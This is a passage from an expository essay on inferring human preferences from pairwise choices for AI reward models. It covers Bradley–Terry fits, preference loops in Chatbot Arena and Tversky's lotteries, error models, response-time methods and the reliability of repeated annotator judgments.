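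The outcome also depends on how often the researcher asks each question. Suppose the person compares A with B 400 times instead of 100, and the percentages stay the same. That pair now has four times the weight, and the fitted utilities become 1.17 for A and 0.93 for B. The order changes once there are more than 140 comparisons of A with B for every 100 of each other pair. If some utility function could reproduce the choices, asking more often about one pair would only make the estimates more precise.

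### Splitting the choices into a utility part and a cyclic part

Subtracting the fitted utility gaps from the actual log-odds leaves the part of the choices that the utilities don't explain. In Xing's example, the fitted gaps are −2e/3 for A over B, 10e/3 for B over C and 8e/3 for A over C. The subtraction leaves 5e/3 each in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A. This remainder is a loop in which each option beats the next by the same amount, so none comes out ahead overall.

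This split is called the Hodge decomposition, and it works for any number of linked options. If we weight each pair by its number of comparisons, the squares of the utility part and the cyclic part add up to the squares of the log-odds, so we can express the cyclic part as a share of the total. The share is zero if a utility function fits exactly. Here the squared log-odds sum to 27e² and the squared cyclic part to 25e²/3, a share of 31%. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the split into the statistical model, so the model can represent loops as well as utilities.

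The cyclic part also determines how much restricting the model to utilities worsens its predictions. Xing shows that when the log-odds are small, this restriction raises the log-loss per choice by about one-eighth of the average squared cyclic part. Dividing a log-loss by 0.693 converts it to bits, and predicting a fair coin toss has a log-loss of 1 bit. In the example, with e = 0.4, the extra loss is about 0.06 bits per choice.

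### The votes in Chatbot Arena

Xing applied this analysis to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed language models a question and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard gives each model a Bradley–Terry score. The options are the models rather than individual answers, so the same pair comes up many times and the comparisons contain loops.

The data came from 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest linked group then had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes, with 43 independent loops. The cyclic share was 4.2%.

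Some cyclic share will appear by chance, because a limited number of votes never gives the exact log-odds. To measure this, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 new sets with the same number of votes per pair. A single utility function generated these votes, so any cyclic share in them was due to sampling. The share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of the sets. The probability of a share of 4.2% or more was 0.008.

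The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06), and disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Coding questions had the largest estimated excess, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but there were too few votes to establish that subjects differed.

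Even if the loops are real, they may not exist in any one voter's preferences, because the votes pool many people and prompts, and pooling alone can create loops. Chatbot Arena also chose which models to pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a later analysis of Arena votes, considers similarity between models as another possible cause, but concludes that the data cannot separate this from differences between voters.

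*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether comparisons fit the model, and warns that the model's predictions and guarantees cannot be trusted if they do not. That seems too strict for the Arena votes. With enough data, a test will reject any model that is slightly wrong, so the size of the misfit matters more than its p-value. The best utilities fit these votes worse than the observed frequencies do by 0.0034 bits per vote, or by about 0.0013 bits after Xing allowed for sampling noise. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* also reports that models designed to represent loops predict new votes hardly any better.

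A single utility per model therefore predicts Arena votes well on average, but a few pairs may still be fitted badly. A small misfit is enough to reverse the ranking of two models whose scores are nearly equal.

### Loops in one person's choices

To find out whether a person's preferences contain loops, researchers have to ask that person about the same pairs many times. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, did this with five lotteries designed to produce loops. Each had a slightly higher chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. In a later version with 2007 prices, the first lottery offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $28.00 and the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $22.40.

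Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of one chance in 24 and pick the larger prize when they compared neighbouring lotteries. They would notice the difference of four chances in 24 between the first and last lotteries, so there they would pick the likelier win. No utility function can represent the preferences of someone who chooses like this, because they prefer the first lottery to the second, the second to the third and so on, but prefer the fifth to the first.

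*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's experiment. Eighteen students took a pretest, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between the lotteries in every pair, and at the end of a session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. Tversky treated a lottery as preferred if the student picked it more than half the time, and he found statistically significant loops in five of the eight.

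Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a loop in majority choices does not imply a loop in preferences. They imagine a student who meets an adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two out of three meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The student suspects she is irrational, but she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days. Her ranking by distance has no loop on any given day, and the loop appears only when the choices from all three days are pooled.

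Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person could have been following some ranking at each moment, even if the ranking changed from one moment to the next. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So the probability of A over C must be at least the probability that the first two hold together, and this is at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

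P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If there are at most five options and every set of three satisfies this inequality in every order, some mixture of rankings can produce the choices. The table shows the results of each test on the examples so far.

| Example | A over B, B over C, A over C (%) | Log-odds around the loop | Majority choices | Triangle sum (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
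| First person | 73, 73, 88 | 0.00 | No loop | 0.58 |
| Second person | 90, 90, 71 | 3.50 | No loop | 1.09 |
| Xing's example, e = 0.4 | 60, 88, 60 | 1.99 | No loop | 0.88 |
| The adviser | 66.7, 66.7, 33.3 | 2.08 | Loop | 1.00 |

Only the first person's choices fit a Bradley–Terry model. The adviser's fit a more general random utility model, in which a single disturbance, such as teaching in another building, shifts the utilities of all the options at once. The second person's majority choices look orderly, but no mixture of rankings could produce the frequencies of those choices. Counting majorities can therefore wrongly suggest that a random utility model fits, or that it doesn't.

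By the triangle test, only one of Tversky's eight participants departed significantly from a mixture of rankings. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already corrected an error in Tversky's statistics, which reduced the number of significant majority loops from five to one. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. It used three sets of five gambles, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals, and each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the triangle inequalities significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce, and both came from the same student. In simulations, the test detected 77% of a wide range of possible violations, so most violations would probably have been detected.

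Ranyard and colleagues analyzed Tversky's data and four replications, including the cash experiment of Regenwetter and colleagues, and reached a different conclusion. They considered models in which people compare lotteries one feature at a time, for example by weighing the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. Choices made this way can form loops, because the person never gives either lottery an overall value. The best-supported model implied violations of both the majority and the triangle conditions for 26 of the 90 people with usable data, and of the majority condition alone for another 15.

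They also tested whether loops were predictable. For four of the studies, they identified 29 people whose pretest or other choices suggested they would have majority loops. The main data strongly supported a model with such loops for 20 of the 29, compared with 5 of 31 people for whom they had not predicted loops.

The two teams disagree partly because 20 choices per pair are not enough to rule out either explanation. Ranyard and colleagues found that models with and without loops both fitted the choices of four of Tversky's eight participants acceptably. Those four count as consistent if the test is only for significant violations, while a comparison of models can favour loops. The successful predictions are hard to explain as noise, so I think some people have loops in their preferences.

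We can't infer from this how common loops are in ordinary choices, because Tversky designed the lotteries to produce them and pretests had picked out 13 of the 90 people as prone to them. The risk of loops is probably greatest when options differ in two features and neighbouring options differ only slightly. A series of answers, each a little more thorough and a little longer than the last, would have the same structure as Tversky's lotteries.

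### When only the order has to be right

For some purposes, utilities that mispredict the choices are good enough. Developers may have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same pick as scores of 200, 5 and −3. Sun and colleagues argue that for this use a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning it puts any two answers in the same order as the true reward does. It doesn't have to predict how often people pick each one.

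They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is one option among several. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, then use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

By this standard, the person who made 90, 90 and 71 picks poses no problem. The fitted utilities get the frequencies wrong but rank A, B and C in the order that the majority of picks supports. In Xing's example the order is wrong, so a developer who used the scores to choose between A and B would get the worse one.

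Sun and colleagues prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the annotators' choices will also mostly agree with the true order. The proof assumes that an annotator's chance of picking the better answer depends only on the true gap between the two answers, and rises with it. Xing's example breaks this assumption. The true gap between A and B is 1, as is the gap between B and C, but the person picks the better option 60% of the time for one pair and 88% for the other. The gap between A and C is 2, yet the person again picks the better option 60% of the time.

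A researcher can check for this problem without knowing the true order. If the assumption holds and A is better than B, then A should do at least as well as B against every third option. With equal numbers of comparisons, A then has more wins than B and gets the higher utility. In Xing's example, A beats B, but A beats C only 60 times in 100, while B beats C 88 times. The second person's choices show the same reversal, 71 against 90, though there the fitted order matches the majority choices. Such a reversal shows which pairs to compare again before relying on their order.

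## Separating preference from systematic error

A utility function can fit a person's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what the person prefers, as in the earlier example where the person liked B's format. Collecting more choices would not have exposed the problem, because that liking affects all of them equally. To correct for it, a researcher needs to know something about how the person's choices differ from their preferences.

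The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this holds even with unlimited data. He imagines a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including which option they would pick in every possible binary choice under every possible condition. Christiano calls working out what the person wants from this table the "easy goal inference problem", because it removes every difficulty of collecting data and computing with it, but he still considers the problem wide open.

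Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. If we want an AI system to serve someone's goals better than they do themselves, we need an error model that specifies which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Whatever remains counts as what they want. This is why Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He suspects that a full account of how people depart from their goals would be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour.

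### Wrong models that predict well

Steinhardt and Evans describe how a wrong error model can affect inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a person's goals from their actions. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a coffee.

In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which doesn't change it. Working earns her a later reward, and the algorithm has to infer how much that reward is worth to her. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth.

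After Alice had waited six days, an algorithm that modeled her as rational apart from random noise gave a very high probability that she valued the reward less than avoiding the work. When she finished the work on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it attributed the whole sequence to noise. Another algorithm, which also modeled hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate), never gave a high probability that she valued the reward so little.

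Someone who values a reward can still keep putting off the work that earns it. Suppose Alice values the work at −1 and the reward, which arrives three days after the work, at 5, and she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth 5/4 − 1 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth 5/5 − 1/2 = 0.5, so she puts it off. The next day she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. On the last day she can no longer postpone the work, so she does it, because 0.25 is better than the 0 she would get from not working. If we treated her behaviour as nine binary choices, eight for waiting and one for working, the Bradley–Terry model would put the utility of waiting log(8) ≈ 2.08 above that of working.

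Testing the model on new choices may not expose such a mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring job to achieve an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that concludes the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of their actions correctly, and could easily do better than one that has roughly the right goal but gets a few details wrong. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect that sufficiently detailed data will favor the right explanation, since someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone who studies for fun. But they point out that language models that ignored grammatical structure long predicted text better than models built around it.

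### Many explanations of the same choices

Behaviour is compatible with any goal if we put no limits on the error model. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and error. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given the reward function.

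The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner compatible with both. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Mindermann and Armstrong treat behaviour as a fixed rule, but the same ambiguity arises with choice probabilities. The table gives three explanations that predict the choices in the first example equally well.

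| Utilities of A, B and C | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Usually picks the better option, following the Bradley–Terry formula |
| −2, −1, 0 | Usually picks the worse option, following the same formula with the sign of the gap reversed |
| 0, 0, 0 | Picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%, out of habit |

Only the utilities 2, 1 and 0 look sensible. The all-zero explanation is what Mindermann and Armstrong call a degenerate pair, which fits the behaviour without explaining it. They describe two more. In one, a person always does the most rewarding thing, where the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. In the other, the person always does the least rewarding thing, with those rewards reversed.

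Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose we have a program for a sensible planner and reward function. With a few more lines, the program can apply the planner to the reward function to get the behaviour, then build a degenerate pair from that behaviour. Degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

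They also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to state the size of each bias in each situation. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to say why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is informal, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture. They prove the results about degenerate and reversed pairs, though the proofs assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

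Inferring preferences may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from behaviour alone. The researchers hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

We can reject the reversed explanation in the table with modest assumptions. Suppose we also offer the person a choice between $10 and $5 several times, and they nearly always take the $10. If we assume that they prefer more money to less, and that they choose between A, B and C in the same way as between sums of money, we can conclude that they don't usually pick the worse option. We couldn't use this test to detect a liking for B's format, because sums of money have no format. Ruling out each kind of error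 requires an assumption or evidence relevant to that error.

### Noise that averages zero but changes the majority

It may seem enough to assume that a person's errors average out. Suppose x is worth 1 less than y to someone, so u(x) − u(y) = −1. On each occasion, noise adds 2 to this difference with probability 0.75 or subtracts 6 from it with probability 0.25. The noise averages zero:

0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.

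If noise makes x's utility exceed y's by 1 on three occasions out of four and fall 7 below it on the fourth, a person picks x 75% of the time, although y is worth more on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices estimates x's utility to be log(75/25) ≈ 1.10 higher than y's. Collecting more choices makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

A person choosing between a spicy dish, x, and a mild one, y, might like x slightly better on most days but far less when their stomach is upset. They would then pick x more often, even if the bad days make its average utility lower than y's. In that case the picks contain a systematic error if the target preference is average utility, even though the noise in the utilities averages out. But x is the right answer if the target is whichever dish they favour on most days.

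The example illustrates a general result that Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe as well known to specialists but rarely stated. Without assumptions about the shape of the noise, choice frequencies reveal nothing about which option has the higher utility. A frequency of 75% shows how often the difference was above zero, but not how far above or below zero it was. If the noise is symmetric, meaning it is equally likely to raise or lower the difference by any given amount, the option with the higher utility is always chosen more often. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both assume symmetric noise. Chambers and colleagues instead assumed directly that people choose the preferred option more often.

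Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that asymmetric noise can arise naturally. In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of winning 20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, where α describes the person's attitude to risk. It varies from one occasion to the next, uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The person takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. Yet the gamble's average utility is 0.05 higher than that of the sure payment.

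This conclusion depends on the choice of units. The calculation sets the utility of the sure payment to 1 for every α. Expected utility theory leaves the unit free, so we could instead set the utility of the prize of 20 to 1 for every α. Every pick would stay the same, but the gamble's utility would be about 0.05 lower on average. When a person's tastes change between occasions, the sign of their average utility depends on how we choose to compare utilities across those occasions.

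### Close differences and hidden differences

Choices can also mislead because people fail to notice what matters. In Xing's model of this, each pair of options has its own default and its own level of attention:

log-odds of A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

An option's value here is how the person would judge it after considering everything relevant. Attention is never negative, and it is high when the difference between the options is easy to see. The default covers influences unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort.

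Suppose an annotator compares the answers in each of two pairs. In the first pair, both answers give the same advice in slightly different words. The gap in value is 0.2 and her attention is 1, so the log-odds are their product, 0.2, and she picks the better answer 55% of the time. In the second pair, one answer contains a serious error that is hard to spot. The gap is 4 but her attention is only 0.05, so the log-odds are also 0.2 and she picks the better answer equally often.

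Xing says the rewording pair is hard to judge because the answers are similar in quality, while the other pair is hard because one answer's error is concealed. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same utility gap of 0.2. For anyone training an AI system, mistaking a hidden difference for a small one is more dangerous than the reverse, because a persuasive but subtly wrong answer will look nearly as good as a correct one.

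More choices of the same kind cannot separate the two cases. Xing's proof starts from any set of log-odds. Pick whatever values and attention levels you like, and set each pair's default to

default = log-odds − attention × (value of A − value of B).

The model then reproduces the choices exactly. In the first example, the log-odds of A over B were 0.99. With attention at 1, the model can fit these log-odds even if B is worth 5 more than A, as long as the default in favour of A is 0.99 + 5 = 5.99.

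Ruling out defaults only partly solves the problem. If every default is zero, the option chosen more than half the time in a pair must have the higher value, because attention can't be negative. But the choices still don't determine the sizes of the gaps between values. Values of 10, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the first person's choices as well as 2, 1 and 0 do if attention is 0.11 for the pair A and B, 0.99 for B and C, and 0.20 for A and C. Unequal attention of this kind also produced the reversed ranking in Xing's earlier example.

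Low attention also makes choices less informative. With no default, the number of choices needed to tell which of two options is better grows as 1/(attention² × gap²). For the same gap, a researcher needs about 400 times as many choices at an attention of 0.05 as at an attention of 1. Xing concludes that choosing pairs carefully can't replace helping people see the differences between the options. For the pair with the concealed error, a fact-checking tool or more reading time would help more than another thousand hurried choices.

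### What response times can add

A researcher can also record how long each pick takes. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this pattern in place of assumptions about the shape of the noise. They assume that the larger the utility difference is at that moment, noise included, the faster a person picks, but the researcher doesn't need to know how much faster.

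Let p be the share of picks that go to x. Let F(x, t) be the share of those picks that the person makes within t seconds, and F(y, t) the corresponding share for y. Their first theorem states that if

p × F(x, t) ≥ (1 − p) × F(y, t) for every time t,

then x's utility is at least as high as y's, whatever the shape of the noise, provided that it averages zero. If the left side is larger at some time, x's utility is strictly higher. The left side is the share of all trials in which the person has picked x by time t, and the right side is the same for y. The condition therefore requires that picks of x are never behind picks of y, however early we stop the clock.

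To see why this works, note that the picks made within t seconds are those in which the utility difference exceeded a certain size v. If x is never behind, then for every v, a difference larger than v in favour of x is at least as common as one in favour of y. The average difference is

u(x) − u(y) = ∫ [P(difference > v) − P(difference < −v)] dv,

where v runs from zero upwards. Nothing inside the integral is ever negative, so the average can't be negative either.

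In the example of the two dishes, the person picks the spicy dish, x, when the difference is +1 and the mild dish, y, when it is −7. Suppose the person takes 1 second to pick when the size of the difference is 7, and 7 seconds when it is 1. The table compares this person with another who also picks x 75% of the time.

| Time since the question | Two dishes: has picked x / y (% of trials) | Another person: has picked x / y (% of trials) |
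|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 / 25 | 20 / 10 |
| 3 seconds | 0 / 25 | 50 / 20 |
| 7 seconds | 75 / 25 | 75 / 25 |

If picks of x also stay ahead at all the times between these, the other person prefers x. For the two dishes, y is ahead early and x is ahead at the end, so the condition holds for neither option and the theorem gives no verdict. (Strictly, the theorem requires differences that vary continuously and without gaps, but spreading the two values out a little and thinly filling the space between them does not change this.)

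It is correct to reach no verdict here, because the researcher doesn't know exactly how time depends on the difference, and the data are therefore compatible with either preference. The same picks and times would occur if the differences were +1 and −2, with a difference of 2 leading to a pick after 1 second. The average would then be 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, and x would have the higher utility. The Bradley–Terry model would have put x ahead in either case.

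Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric and larger utility differences lead to faster choices, the condition always identifies the preferred option. If a researcher has plenty of data and neither option meets the condition, at least one of those assumptions must be false.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues published a later version of the paper in 2021, with an application to choices between snacks. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that the method correctly predicted 81% of choices left out of the analysis. In their own study, which used two sets of choices between gambles, the method correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices. Standard methods that assume particular shapes for the utility function and the noise reached at most 60% and 59%. However, to make a prediction for every new pair, they had to assume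 symmetric noise. Their results are good evidence that response times carry information about utility, but don't test the first theorem's claim that the method works with any noise.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) did apply the criterion without assuming symmetry. It extended the criterion to preferences that may form loops and reanalyzed the two sets of gamble choices. Among the loops of options for which the criterion revealed a preference in every pair, 19% in one set and 14% in the other were loops in the preferences themselves. If closer decisions take longer, noise around a single ranking cannot explain these cases. This supports the view of Ranyard and colleagues that some people's preferences contain loops.

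### When response times mislead

Much evidence supports the assumption that closer decisions take longer. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, cite many laboratory experiments and some field studies, including one in which journal editors took longer over papers whose quality made the decision closer. But they list conditions under which the assumption can fail. People differ in their general speed, though researchers can often correct for this by timing their answers to a baseline question. People may also decide some questions by instinct and others by deliberation.

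The complexity of a comparison also affects how long people take to choose. Someone choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar will answer at once, while the choice between Paris and Rome takes longer. The quick answer shows that the question was easy, not that the dollar matters more than the difference between the cities. The problem is obvious with annotators, who need time to read two long answers however much the answers differ in value.

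The first theorem also assumes that the noise averages zero, so it does not address errors that push every pick in the same direction. If an annotator's liking for long answers always adds the same amount to their utility, she will pick them often and quickly, and the theorem will imply that she prefers them. Similarly, if she overlooks a false statement, she may quickly and confidently pick the answer that contains it. Response times then show which answer seemed better to her at the time, which is the wrong target if we want her judgment after careful reading.

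Benkert and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes use response times to correct for the effect of a default if they can reverse the default. They consider people who choose under one of two defaults that push choices towards different options. They assume the two defaults would affect a truly indifferent person equally strongly, in opposite directions.

Suppose one group of annotators sees answer A first, a similar group sees answer B first, and coming first adds an amount h to an answer's appeal. When A comes first, everyone who truly prefers A feels a difference of more than h in its favour, so they pick it faster than an indifferent person would. People who pick A only because it came first feel a smaller difference and take longer. The same holds for B when B comes first. We therefore look for a time limit at which the share of the first group that has picked A and the share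 of the second group that has picked B add up to 100%. If 60% of the first group have picked A and 40% of the second group have picked B within four seconds, then 60% of people truly prefer A.

Benkert and colleagues tested their method on data from an experiment that also included a neutral condition with no default. They report that its predictions were close to the choices in the neutral condition and more accurate than those of other methods. The method offers a way to deal with the order effects that left Bernheim and Rangel's procedure without a ranking. But it works only for influences that a researcher can identify and reverse, so it cannot correct for an annotator's failure to notice a false statement, which has no opposite.

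### How much a small error in the model matters

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct utilities. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for algorithms that learn from demonstrations of a task. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the true probabilities of a person's actions with those the algorithm assumes.

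Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the action probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. They consider such a person unlikely, since nobody's biases affect one precise steering angle but not the angles next to it.

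Their positive result excludes cases of this kind. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that its graph curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound on the squared error. Roughly, the condition rules out people who like chocolate less, relative to vanilla, as the reward for chocolate increases.

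The Bradley–Terry model shows what c means in practice. For a single pair, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first option. It is 0.25 when the picks are evenly split and close to zero when they are nearly unanimous. If a small bias makes a person pick the first option 51% of the time instead of 50%, the learned utility gap is wrong by log(51/49) = 0.04. If the bias instead raises the percentage from 98 to 99, the gap is wrong by log(99/1) − log(98/2) = 0.70. The same one-point change in choice probability makes the error in the utility gap about 18 times as large. Large learned gaps are therefore the most sensitive to a slightly wrong error model.

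In simulations, Hong and colleagues gave artificial agents biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling their movements. Small differences between the algorithm's assumptions and the agents' actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from a model trained to imitate these players. Its estimate steadily improved as its assumptions moved from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played.

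These results don't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong, because Hong and colleagues assume that the right error model would identify a unique reward function. Their bound also depends on the divergence between how a person with the true reward function is assumed to behave and how she actually behaves, so nobody can calculate it from choices alone. A researcher who wrongly assumes that an annotator doesn't favour long answers may reproduce all her choices and see no sign that the divergence is large. In Lunar Lander, the experimenters could measure the error because they had chosen the landing pad's position.

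## Asking the same people again

A researcher can ask someone the same question twice and see whether the answer changes, even without knowing what the person truly prefers. This tests reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result. It doesn't test validity, which is how well the measurement captures what the researcher wants to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

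### How to repeat a comparison

The simplest method is to show the same pair again later. Ghafouri and colleagues advise leaving at least 20 other questions in between, and preferably waiting for a new session, so that the annotator doesn't just remember her first pick. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but too few to rank careful annotators against each other. If an annotator would give the same answer 80% of the time, the rate measured over 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Random answers would match 50% of the time on average.

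The researcher can also reword the question without changing its meaning, or reverse the order of the two options. Ghafouri and colleagues link each kind of change to a different problem. An annotator whose answer changes when only time has passed may have had no preference to report. If her answer changes with the wording, she may have constructed the preference from whatever the wording brought to mind. If it changes with the order, she may be saving effort by settling for the first acceptable option.

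None of these is a firm diagnosis, partly because a random utility model already predicts that answers will change. If a person picks A with probability p each time, independently, the chance of the same pick on two occasions is

p² + (1 − p)².

| Utility gap between A and B | Picks of A | Same pick on two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

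Someone who changes their answer on 39% of repeats may be behaving exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for two options whose utilities differ by 1. Comparing repeats within a session with repeats across sessions is more informative. If a person gives the same answer more often within a session, something probably changed between sessions, though they may also have remembered their first answer.

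Reversing the order allows the researcher to estimate the effect of position. Suppose an annotator picks answer A 80% of the time when it appears first and 40% of the time when it appears second. If coming first always adds the same amount h to an answer's log-odds, then

gap + h = log(80/20) = 1.39,
gap − h = log(40/60) = −0.41,

so the gap is 0.49 in favour of A and h is 0.90. She mildly prefers A but is drawn more strongly to whichever answer comes first. If the researcher had always shown A first, she would have repeated her pick 68% of the time, and the repeats would have given no hint of the problem. When the order changes between two occasions, her picks agree only 44% of the time, less often than coin tosses would.

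### Why a steady answer can be wrong

A systematic error can make choices more consistent. Suppose the target preference is an annotator's judgment after careful reading, which favours A over B by 0.5 in log-odds. Without the systematic error, she would pick A 62% of the time and repeat her pick 53% of the time. But B contains a false statement that she never notices, and its confident tone adds 2 to B's log-odds. She now wrongly picks B 82% of the time and repeats her pick 70% of the time.

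Asking the same people again also can't reveal whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently from one another. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing whether the same question works differently in different groups. Repeats are still useful for detecting unstable answers, because utilities fitted to those answers can't closely match any independent ranking.

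### Choosing between kidney patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two online studies in which people chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Each session had 60 questions, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers analyzed answers only from people who had completed at least 300 questions, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second.

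Stability here means the share of occasions on which a person made their own more common choice. It averaged about 99% for the pairs with an obvious answer and between 86% and 90% for the four pairs on which participants disagreed most. These figures make people's choices look more consistent than they are, because stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who chose by coin toss on ten occasions would average 62%. A person with a stability of 86% would give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time.

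In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and patient B would gain 20, but A had a dependent and had waited longer. Overall, participants picked A 53% of the time. If each participant had had a 53% chance of picking A every time, average stability would have been about 60%, but it was 86%. So participants differed from each other much more than they varied in their own answers. This favours Hausman's account, in which each person has their own ranking, over the idea that people improvise a new preference on each occasion.

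Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm each pick or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. For the pair above, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on picks that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on picks that matched it. Changes were more common when the two patients were close in value. Boerstler and colleagues calculated the gap in value by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, with a weight for each feature, to each person's choices. For the hard pairs in the second study, the rank correlation between this gap and stability was 0.54. A random utility model predicts such a relationship, although the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same choices.

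They then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in the second study. As a baseline, they did the same with artificial choices that followed a fixed rule without error, such as favouring whoever had waited longer and breaking ties with the other features in turn.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
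|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Different people, all sessions | 75% | 73% |

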